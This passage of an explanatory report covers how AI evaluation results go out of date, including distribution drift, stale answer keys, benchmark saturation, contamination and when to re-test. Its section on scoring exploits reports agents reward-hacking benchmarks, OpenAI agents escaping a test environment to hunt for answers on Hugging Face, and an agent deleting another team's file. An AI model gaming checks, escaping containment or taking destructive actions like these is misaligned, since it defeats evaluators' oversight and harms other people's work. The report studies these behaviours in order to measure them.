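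Liu's agent is a simple example. It kept using the same language model to write its answers, but after every round it changed how often it used each prompting method. Eight runs of the same procedure in May ended with values between 0.74 and 1.74. None of those runs could have served as the version to test, because each agent had learned something different and would have kept learning.

Earlier exchanges don't always change a model's behaviour. In one experiment, the *Calibrated Instrument* study placed 100 exchanges full of harmful medical advice before each question and found little or no drift in Qwen's answers. However, reasoning was on, and it may have hidden some drift, as it had hidden most of the effect of harmful training.

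Testing can change a system that learns. If the refund agent saves notes while it works through the 400 requests, it may do better on a second run because it has notes from the first, and it may then apply those notes to real customers. To avoid this, the shop can copy the agent with its notes, switch off learning in the copy, and test the copy. The score then describes the agent as it was when the staff copied it, so the record should include the notes along with the model name and the instructions.

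A claim about how the agent will behave after another month of learning needs a different test. The staff could start several copies from the same state, give each a different month of old requests, and test them at the end. If the copies score between 96% and 97%, the order and mix of requests probably matter little. If one of them falls to 85%, the shop knows that further learning can make its agent worse, even if the copy in use is still doing well.

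The shop can also stop the agent from applying new notes until a copy that uses them has passed the test. The agent then changes in a series of fixed versions instead of continuously, and each version has its own record and score. It will learn more slowly, and the staff will need a separate set of requests for choosing notes, as they did for refining the instructions.

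## Detecting changes in users, tasks and surroundings

Suppose the shop extends its return period from 14 days to 30, but nobody updates the agent's instructions. When a customer asks to return a lamp after 20 days, the agent follows the old policy and wrongly refuses. Yet if the staff rerun the 400 test requests with the old answer key, the agent will still score 97%.

Rerunning the benchmark can reveal a change in the agent but not in its context of use, because the rerun repeats the old requests and the old reference answers. That context includes the mix of requests, the correct answers, and how people use and rely on the agent, any of which may change.

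*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) makes a simpler distinction between a shift in the prompts a frozen model receives and a shift in how well a model handles prompts after an update. The lamp example fits neither category. The request is of a familiar kind and the model is the same, but a decision that used to be right is now wrong.

### A change in the mix of requests

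An average score depends on the proportions of easy and hard items. Evaluators who know the accuracy on each type can recalculate the average for a new mix:

expected accuracy = sum over all types of (share of requests × accuracy on that type)

In the original refund test, the agent got 99.1% of the simple requests right and 88.8% of the complex ones, which made up 20% of the total. If complex requests rise to half of all cases, the expected accuracy falls:

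old mix: 0.8 × 317/320 + 0.2 × 71/80 = 97.0%

new mix: 0.5 × 317/320 + 0.5 × 71/80 = 93.9%

The agent is no worse at either type, but its expected accuracy is now below the 95% that the shop claimed.

This reasoning comes from traditional software engineering. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies it to language models. Engineers describe how a system is used with an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each demand users make. The probability of failure is the total frequency of the demands on which the system fails. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused trouble roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

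In the evaluation Zhao uses as an example for language models, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. By the formula above, someone could expect 83.8% accuracy if 80% of their work resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, and 62.3% if the mix were reversed. The evaluation's own mixes were also illustrative, so the example shows how the arithmetic works but isn't evidence of a real change in use.

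The formula assumes that accuracy within each type is unchanged. That may be false if complex requests have increased because the shop now sells furniture. The 88.8% came from last year's complex requests, none of which were about furniture. Accuracy can change even when the same request is put in different words. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of one older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. The staff should therefore test the agent on some of the new complex requests before they trust the recalculated figure.

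The figure is also less certain than the original score, because half of it now depends on only 80 test items:

standard error = √(0.5² × 0.0054² + 0.5² × 0.0353²) ≈ 0.018

The two decimals inside the brackets are the standard errors for simple and complex requests. The 95% interval runs from 90.4% to 97.4%, about 3.5 points either side of the best estimate. That estimate is below the claim, but the shop can't rule out that the agent still meets it. Testing another 320 complex requests would reduce that margin to about 1.6 points.

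Measuring the mix takes much less work. If employees label 200 randomly chosen recent requests as simple or complex, they can estimate the share of complex ones to within about 7 percentage points. An error of that size changes the expected accuracy by only 0.7 points.

### A change in the correct answers

The grocery-delivery company Instacart provides a useful example of sudden drift, but people have retold it inaccurately. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) write in *AI Impermanence* that the accuracy of the company's algorithm for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed shopping habits. They add that Instacart seems to have noticed too late.

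The figures come from a June 2020 *Fortune* article, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). Vanian reports that they concerned predictions of whether a product would be available in a particular store. Instacart describes its availability and replacement models as separate. Vanian also reports that the drop alerted the engineers to the need for retraining, which doesn't suggest that they overlooked it.

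The 61% may be the share of ordered items that shoppers found, rather than the model's accuracy. Vanian attributes it to "a metric used to evaluate how many items are found at a store". Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview with its chief technology officer, reports that the number of ordered items that shoppers found fell by nearly 30% at the beginning of March. The two measures differ because a model that correctly predicts that an item is out of stock is accurate even though the shopper does not find it.

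On either reading, the same question now had a different answer. A store that nearly always had toilet paper in February might have none in March. The mix of orders changed too, as customers stockpiled particular products and the average basket grew by more than 35% in a month. Instacart had been using the previous 30 days of data to predict availability, and cut this to a week or even three days, which gave it more recent data but less of it. Vanian reports a new limit of ten days and says that the metric had recovered to about 85% by June.

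Instacart got quick feedback because its shoppers mark each item as found or not found. A company that buys houses may wait months to learn whether it paid too much. Brecker and colleagues say that Zillow's pricing algorithm overvalued houses because Zillow didn't adjust it to a changing market. They say Zillow lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021. Their mistake about Instacart is a reason to check these details before relying on them.

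Answer keys can also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) identifies benchmark questions whose answers change over time, looks up the current answers online, and compares them with the key and with models' responses. If the key is out of date, a model can lose marks for giving the current answer.

After changing its return period, the shop can check its answer key without running the agent again. Staff mark the test requests that the new policy would decide differently, correct the answers to those requests, and rescore the agent's saved responses. If the new policy reverses 20 answers, all of which the agent used to get right, the agent's score falls from 97% to 92%.

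### A change in how people use the system

Customers may discover that the agent seldom asks for a photograph when they report damage in transit, and some will then report damage that never happened. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that once users adapt to a system, "the model becomes part of the data-generating mechanism". The shop's old requests came from people who had not yet learned how to get money out of this agent, so those requests may not show how future customers will behave.

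Employees adapt too. Suppose the agent makes errors on 3% of requests, and the employee who approves its decisions catches nine in ten of them. If the employee comes to trust the agent and catches only half, the share of customers who get a wrong decision rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though the agent's accuracy hasn't changed.

Reliance can also change what people can do without help. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students, which Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Students with access to GPT-4 did better in mathematics practice, but worse than the control group once the researchers removed that access. A version with safeguards for tutoring largely avoided this harm. The experiment is good evidence that an assistant's design affects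 what its users learn, but it can't show how often people lose skills in ordinary use. In the shop, employees who seldom decide refunds may similarly become worse at spotting the agent's errors.

### What practitioners told NIST

To learn which changes organisations struggle to detect, NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 attendees from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the largest had 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. (These add up to 216, though the report gives a total of over 250.) Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the NIST report AI 800-4, combine the attendees' comments with a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

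- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operational: does the infrastructure provide a consistent service?
- Human factors: are the outputs of high quality, and can people understand the system?
- Security: is the system open to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote "human flourishing"?

A change in the mix of refund requests or in the correct answers belongs mainly under functionality. In that category, the attendees had less trouble deciding what to monitor than finding good methods. Rao and colleagues note that drift is hard to detect, that reliable correct answers to compare outputs with are scarce, and that agreed baselines and thresholds for action are lacking.

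Changes in use belong mainly under human factors, the category with the longest list of problems. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature excerpts, so Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers have neglected them. One attendee asked how to document "interpretive drift", the way users change their behaviour as they get used to a system.

Across all six categories, the main gaps were a lack of trusted standards for methods and tools, poor sharing of information between organisations, and little direct insight into the models. Cost, staff shortages and the pace of change made these gaps worse.

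The report is a useful collection of practitioners' difficulties, but it doesn't measure how common or serious each one is. The organisers invited people who were already interested in monitoring. The literature review stopped in June 2025, so it leaves out newer methods such as OpenAI's deployment simulation.

### Logs, complaints, incident reports and field studies

An organisation can look for changes in several kinds of records, but each is incomplete. The refund agent's logs contain every request, so they can show changes in the number, type or wording of requests and in how often employees overrule the agent, but not which decisions were right. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable after deployment. The shop can get some correct answers by having employees decide a random sample of recent requests without seeing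 the agent's decisions.

Complaints contain information about errors, but only from people with a reason to complain. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may complain, but one who wrongly receives 180 euros probably won't. NIST's attendees saw a similar problem with pop-up surveys, which most people ignore and unhappy people answer. If complaints rise from 10 to 20 a month, the agent may be making twice as many errors, or the shop may have sold twice as much or made its complaint form easier to find. Still, a complaint identifies a particular decision that someone can check, and several about the same rule may be the first sign that the agent's policy is out of date.

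An incident report describes a serious failure in detail, often with its cause. A single report can show that a failure is possible, even if no test included it. A collection of reports is poor evidence of how common the failure is, partly because incidents often come to light through news coverage, as one attendee pointed out. Reports also tend to miss small harms to many people. If the agent underpays 3,000 customers by 2 euros each, the error may never be reported as an incident.

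Researchers usually have to watch or interview people in a field study to find out why they behave as they do. The shop's logs might show that an employee approved a refund in four seconds, but an observer could learn whether the employee recognised an easy case or had stopped reading. However, one attendee complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a low-risk study, and by then people may be using the system differently.

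### Crash reports and comparisons between self-driving cars

Organisations also keep records because a regulator requires them, but reusing these as evidence of performance is risky. The position paper *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) explains the risk with two sets of American data on automated driving.

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stops driving or a person takes over. A company with few disengagements may have a better system, or it may have tested on easier roads. The reports leave out testing on private roads, in simulation and in other states. California has also changed its reporting rules, so even one company's figures may not be comparable over time.

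The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports, but some are incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash. The reports also lack a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, so a reader can't tell from them whether ten crashes happened over one million miles or ten million.

Dividing crash counts by mileage helps but isn't enough to make a comparison fair. Lin and colleagues discuss an early study by Kusano and colleagues, who compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driverless trips with benchmarks for human drivers. Such a comparison also has to match the places, types of road and driving conditions. Waymo's involvement made the study possible, because the company had the mileage data, but it also gave the evaluators an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues think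 operators should still be able to take part in evaluations, with open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", a statement of what the evaluators want to claim, which outcome they measured, how much exposure there was, where the claim applies, how they collected the data, and who had access to it. It offers no new data and does not test the contract in practice, but its argument is convincing for comparisons between companies. The argument applies less strongly when a company compares its own system's results from month to month, if the reporting rules, exposure and conditions stay much the same.

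The same problem could arise with the refund agent. Suppose the card company requires the shop to log every payment that a customer disputes. An agent that granted every refund request would cause very few disputes over refunds but lose the shop a great deal of money. The log would meet the card company's requirements but be useless for checking whether the agent follows the refund policy.

### Whether past conversations represent future ones

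Reweighting a score or sampling recent requests assumes that the coming weeks will resemble the period the data came from. Mukundan and colleagues doubt that evaluators can justify this assumption for open-ended conversation. What people type depends on their own choices, the interface and the model's earlier replies, so a record of past conversations can't establish what process will produce the next ones. Specifying a probability distribution over possible inputs doesn't make future users follow it. They conclude that without a good argument connecting the test data to future use, an average score doesn't guarantee performance.

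Forecasts from recent conversations have nevertheless been fairly accurate. In the deployment simulations by Williams and colleagues, forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts based on public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The age of the public data may explain only part of the difference, since it also came from different users. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts are conditional on the conversations they sampled, and warn that new applications, world events or seasonal habits could change future conversations.

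Mukundan and colleagues are right that such forecasts are not guaranteed to hold. Instacart's 30 days of data were a sound basis for prediction until March 2020. But a developer can still make useful estimates, and can test whether use changes slowly enough for short-term forecasts by forecasting last month's use from the months before it. Repeated success is evidence that it does, but much weaker evidence about use next year.

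Mukundan and colleagues also accept that a bounded workflow may have a defensible distribution of inputs. The refund agent is a good candidate because it follows one written policy and handles only English-language requests about orders under 200 euros. The shop can count requests outside those limits and send them to an employee.

When the frequencies are uncertain, Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles. For the refund agent, the best estimate of accuracy stays at or above 95% as long as complex requests make up no more than about 39% of the total. For the whole 95% interval to stay above 95%, the limit is about 22%, barely more than the present share. The shop could raise that limit by testing a larger number of complex requests.

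## Recognising when a benchmark no longer informs about newer models

Suppose suppliers offer the shop several newer agents that each get 396 to 398 of the 400 test requests right. This doesn't affect the old agent's score of 97%, but the test can't show which newer agent is best, because a difference of two errors in 400 could easily be chance.

A benchmark result can remain true of an old system even when the benchmark can no longer test a new one. Evaluators may learn little about newer systems from a once-sound benchmark because nearly all of them succeed, because they have been exposed to the answers, or because they can score well without doing the task.

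### When nearly every answer is right

A benchmark is saturated when the systems being compared score so high that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, became saturated quickly. The best score on its hardest part, Tier 4, was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, and QbitAI reports that Epoch then declared it saturated.

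The one-parameter item response model shows how much a benchmark loses in this way. If p is the probability of a correct answer, a small increase in ability raises p at a rate of p(1 − p). The variance of a right-or-wrong answer, which measures its randomness, is also p(1 − p). The information that an item carries about ability is the square of the rate divided by the variance:

information = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)

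The maximum is 0.25, for an item that a system answers correctly half the time. If all the problems in Tier 4 were equally hard, the figures would be:

| System | Score | Information per problem | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | 5% | 0.048 | 19% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 0.113 | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 0.236 | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 0.023 | 9% |

Each problem therefore gives about a tenth as much information about Astra as about a system that solves half of the problems. It would take about 510 problems to measure Astra's ability as precisely as 48 problems measure the other system's. Real problems differ in difficulty, which reduces the information further. The table also shows that Tier 4 was not very informative at launch, when it was too hard for every system.

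A model one unit more able than Astra would score 99.1%, a gain of less than one problem out of 48. The same increase in ability would gain a model that scores 50% about 11 problems.

Scores on a saturated benchmark can still be accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which had no existing solutions to memorise. A saturated benchmark can also support a claim that a model meets a minimum standard. The agent that got 396 of the 400 refund requests right has a Wilson interval of 97.5% to 99.6%, well above the 95% that the shop requires.

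### A ceiling below 100%

A benchmark can saturate well short of a perfect score if some of its items are broken. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source Python software. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

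OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a model that fixed the problem with a differently named function would fail.

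There are about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass any of them legitimately, the highest fair score would be about 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

The flaws had been there since OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, but they matter more as models improve. While models still fail many of the sound tasks, the broken ones lower every model's score without greatly affecting comparisons. Once models solve the sound tasks, the broken ones account for most of the remaining failures. When scores level off, evaluators should therefore read the failed items before concluding that models have stopped improving.

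### Contamination: answers that models have seen before

Contamination can raise a model's score without any improvement in the capability being measured. One sign of contamination is that a model solves a task without being given enough information to do so. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly specify. The model's chain of thought showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

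OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorised. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix exactly. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from another fix. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because of the flawed tests and the contamination. It concluded that score increases no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work. The audit is convincing evidence that all the tested models had seen some tasks, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. To measure that, evaluators need to compare scores on old items with scores on equally difficult ones that the models can't have seen.

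Epoch AI has made a comparison of this kind. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, while Epoch withholds others. If access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, it should have done better on the problems that OpenAI could use for training:

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems with solutions available to OpenAI | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
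| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant. The Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what contamination would produce. The 10-point gap in the easier tiers has a 95% interval from about −4 to +25 points, so the comparison can't rule out a considerable advantage there. OpenAI's access to solutions also doesn't mean that it trained the model on them.

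noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on that model's published results, reports a much larger gap. Astra scored 100% on a security benchmark but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have scored higher on the original because its training data included those vulnerabilities, or the new tasks may be harder. Evaluators could check by giving both versions to an older model, trained before the historical vulnerabilities became public. If the older model also does much worse on the new version, the new tasks are probably harder.

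### High scores from exploiting the scoring rule

An agent can also satisfy a benchmark's checks without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found examples of agents gaming the scoring in its own evaluations. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to a security evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

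The tendency to cheat varies widely between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and a model's result is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Results ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

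*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a forbidden boundary as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

These rates describe Gray Swan's scenarios, so they can't be used to correct a score on another benchmark. They do show that two agents with the same score may have earned it very differently. If a benchmark's scoring is easy to exploit, it will tend to inflate the scores of the agents that cheat most.

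Evaluators look for exploits mainly by checking transcripts. METR uses language models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs for its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and human reviewers decide whether to change the scores. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that its automatic monitor may miss some cases, so the cheating rates it reports are lower bounds.

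*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a way to avoid relying on a reader's judgement. The designers plant exploits in the tasks, and a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the use of known exploits easy to count, but an agent may still find one that the designers didn't plant.

Another warning sign is a large gap between automatic scores and human judgements of the same work. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people assessed their work as a whole. Such a gap may be due to cheating, but people may also object to faults that the tests were never meant to check.

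### Which old results survive

Saturation does not change old results. GPT-5 Pro still solved six Tier 4 problems, however many Astra can solve. Contamination affects an old result only if the old model had also seen the items. A model trained before anyone published them cannot have seen them. However, SWE-bench took its tasks from public software projects, so a model trained before the benchmark existed could still have seen the fixes.

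Evaluators need the transcripts of the original run to find out whether an old system exploited the scoring. If a test turns out to be broken, they can rescore the saved responses of both old and new systems.

### How METR changed its tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had to extend its best-known benchmark as models became too capable for it. The benchmark measures a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is how long a human expert needs to complete the task, and METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths.

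The tasks that determined the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This became a problem when Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes its width to the benchmark being nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

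METR published a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and the results of a more extensive change in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

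The open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement, and they also show progress. A year earlier, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. It rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". However, such ratings are hard to turn into a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects this to remain difficult.

The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used item response theory to analyse the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends checking the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI when a benchmark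 grows to include longer tasks.

### The costs of keeping a benchmark useful

Private items are a good defence against contamination, and Gray Swan keeps its own private for this reason. However, outsiders can't check private items for mistakes. Privacy is also hard to maintain, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to its provider. The shop's requests aren't public, but the agent's supplier may store them and train on them unless the contract forbids it.

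Harder items are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people complete each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks. If models improved on them as quickly as they have on FrontierMath's Tier 4, the tasks might be useful for little more than a year.

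Regularly replacing items limits the damage from any leak, but every new item needs the same checks as the originals. Retiring a benchmark takes little work, but it ends a series of comparable results, and the replacement may be no better. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

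OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks in one review, and software engineers counted 249 in another. On those counts, 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some broken ones, which is possible because some tests accept incomplete solutions. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, but pointed out that better models also make such flaws easier to find.

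### Putting two versions on one scale

An 80% score on a harder version may represent more ability than 97% on the old one. To compare them, evaluators can include some of the old items in the new version. They fit the item response model to each version's results, which gives the shared items a difficulty on each scale. The average difference between these difficulties shows how far apart the two scales are:

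shift = average of (old difficulty − new difficulty) over the shared items

ability on the old scale = ability on the new scale + shift

Suppose the shop tests several agents on each version of its refund test, and 20 complex requests appear in both. The average difficulty of these requests is 1.0 on the old scale and 0.2 on the new one, so adding 0.8 converts a value on the new scale to the old one. An agent with an ability of 2.5 on the new scale has 3.3 on the old.

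Now suppose that five of the 20 shared requests have leaked into the newer agents' training data. The newer agents answer them from memory, so each of the five looks 2.4 units easier. The average new difficulty of the shared requests falls from 0.2 to −0.4, and the shift rises to 1.4. The agent that belongs at 3.3 appears at 3.9. Every result on the new version rises by the same 0.6 units, even for an agent that never saw the leaked requests.

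The staff can detect this by comparing the shifts of individual requests. The 15 sound requests would show shifts of about 0.8, and the five leaked ones about 3.2. Removing those five restores the link. But if most of the shared requests had leaked, the sound ones would look like the exceptions. The shared requests should therefore stay private. They also shouldn't be too easy, because if every newer agent gets a request right, the model can't estimate how easy it is, and the request can't help link the versions.

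Evaluators can also link two versions of a benchmark by running the same systems on both. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates for 14 of the 33 models measured on its original tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. METR left out some of the other models because they were no longer publicly available. The shop could run its current agent on both versions, but only while the supplier still offers the same model.

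## Deciding when to test again

Whichever version of the refund test the shop uses, the result will go out of date as the agent, the customers or the employees who check the agent's work change. Testing every day would cost too much, so the shop has to decide how long it can rely on each result.

### How evidence ages

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) calls evidence temporally valid if it is still relevant given how fast a system and its surroundings are changing. An experiment lacks temporal validity if the group of users it studied no longer exists, or if the developers have since retrained the system it tested.

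In their framework, a decision is justified when confidence in it exceeds a threshold that the organisation sets beforehand. The threshold is higher where mistakes are dangerous. Confidence depends on the evidence, so it can fall even if the system stays exactly the same. Srivastava and Sah illustrate this with a curve:

confidence after t weeks = confidence at the start × e^(−λt)

Here λ is the rate of decay. Suppose the shop starts with a confidence of 0.95 and needs at least 0.80. If λ is 0.02 per week, its confidence falls to 0.80 after ln(0.95/0.80)/0.02, or about 8.6 weeks. At 0.05 per week, it takes about 3.4 weeks.

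Srivastava and Sah call the curve illustrative. They didn't derive it from data or prescribe a way to measure confidence, so the shop would have to find its own numbers. The curve also falls to zero, although they write elsewhere that confidence should fall only to the level it would have without any evidence. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the curve, is that organisations should measure how fast their evidence ages and set the time between tests accordingly, instead of following calendar convention.

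An exponential curve can describe what the staff know about an old result even though real changes are often sudden, an objection Srivastava and Sah raise themselves. When the shop extends its return period, for example, the agent's instructions become wrong overnight. If such changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per week, the probability that none has happened after t weeks is e^(−λt). With one change every 20 weeks on average, an old result has a 67% chance of still holding after 8 weeks and a 50% chance after 14. Once the staff learn of a change, these odds no longer apply and they should test again.

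### An interviewing agent and its reviewers

Measuring how fast evidence ages requires testing the same deployed system repeatedly. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. Reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They checked each recording against nine groups of criteria, such as conversation structure, delays and sound quality, and the average of the nine formed an index. They also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session.

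Reviewer A worked alone until 21 May, when Reviewer B joined and began scoring roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. On the same batches, B's index scores were lower than A's by 0.79 of the standard deviation (SD) across interviews.

A change of reviewers can therefore look like a change in the agent:

observed change = real change + (change in a reviewer's share × that reviewer's severity)

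Severity is how much higher or lower a reviewer scores than the reference reviewer, here A. B scores 0.79 SD lower than A. Between 9 May and 10 August, B's share of the work rose from zero to 43%, which lowered the average score by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 SD. The score adjusted for reviewers rose by 0.48 SD over the same period, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 SD because B's larger share offset most of the gain.

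Over the whole period, the raw index had almost no trend (0.002 SD per month). After adjusting for reviewers and smoothing out noise between batches, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.53 SD from the end of March to 10 August. Reviewer A's scores, which need no adjustment, also rose steadily. This is good evidence that the change of reviewers hid a real rise in scores.

A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because reviewer B was 1.40 SD stricter than reviewer A on delays but only 0.13 SD stricter on conversation structure. They mostly agreed about events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B also flagged fewer critical failures than A, despite being stricter on the index.

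### When reviewers' standards change

Zhang and Esposito's adjustment assumes no rater drift, meaning that each reviewer's strictness stayed constant. They could only partly check this. Reviewer B gave lower scores than reviewer A in all nine batches they shared, but the gap varied between 0.53 and 0.90 SD, more than chance would explain. The assumption is good enough for measuring a trend over months, but not for judging a single batch.

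If both reviewers had become more lenient by the same amount, the gap between them would have stayed the same and the agent would have seemed to improve. One way to detect this is to mix some of March's recordings into the August batch without telling the reviewers. Because the recordings are the same, higher scores the second time would mean that the reviewers had become more lenient.

Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two reviewers and having at least one reviewer work on all the batches. They also advise treating each new version of a model judge as a new reviewer.

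The shop's checks of live decisions depend on raters much more than the refund test does, because the test is scored against a settled answer key. Suppose one employee accepts 97% of the agent's decisions and then hands half the work to a colleague who would accept 93% of the same decisions. The acceptance rate falls to 95%, although the agent hasn't changed. The shop can measure the difference between the two employees by having both check the same 200 decisions.

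### How quickly the results went out of date

During the study, micro1 released three updates that affected the agent's behaviour, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July. But the largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 SD, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, when the firm recorded no release. Someone may have changed a setting without logging it, the supplier may have updated the model without changing its name, or the firm may have been interviewing different people. The April update may also have taken several batches to show its full effect.

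Zhang and Esposito estimated that the index typically moved by 0.086 SD a week for reasons the firm's records don't explain. They calculated that if testing stopped, uncertainty about the index would reach 0.20 SD after about five weeks, which is as large as the biggest change they saw around any release. The firm could then no longer tell whether a change of that size had happened.

The five-week estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the weekly movement runs from 0.041 to 0.180 SD, which gives a useful life of 1 to 21 weeks. The estimate also depends heavily on one event in late May. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for a separate jump at that point, the estimated weekly movement fell to zero. The rate of critical failures changed more gradually, rising from 2.8% at the end of March to a peak of 6.3% in May, then falling to 2.5% in August.

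### What the interview study can't show

The firm's support tickets provide a partial check on the reviewers. From May to September, the ratio of interview-related tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month. The number of interview-related tickets did not fall, but the firm was conducting many more interviews and technical tickets were increasing. Not everyone who has a bad interview complains, so the tickets are evidence that the interviews improved but do not show by how much.

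The study can't show that the evaluation programme caused the improvement. The firm evaluated the agent throughout, so the study has no unevaluated agent for comparison, and no entry in the change log cites a reviewer's finding as the reason for a change.

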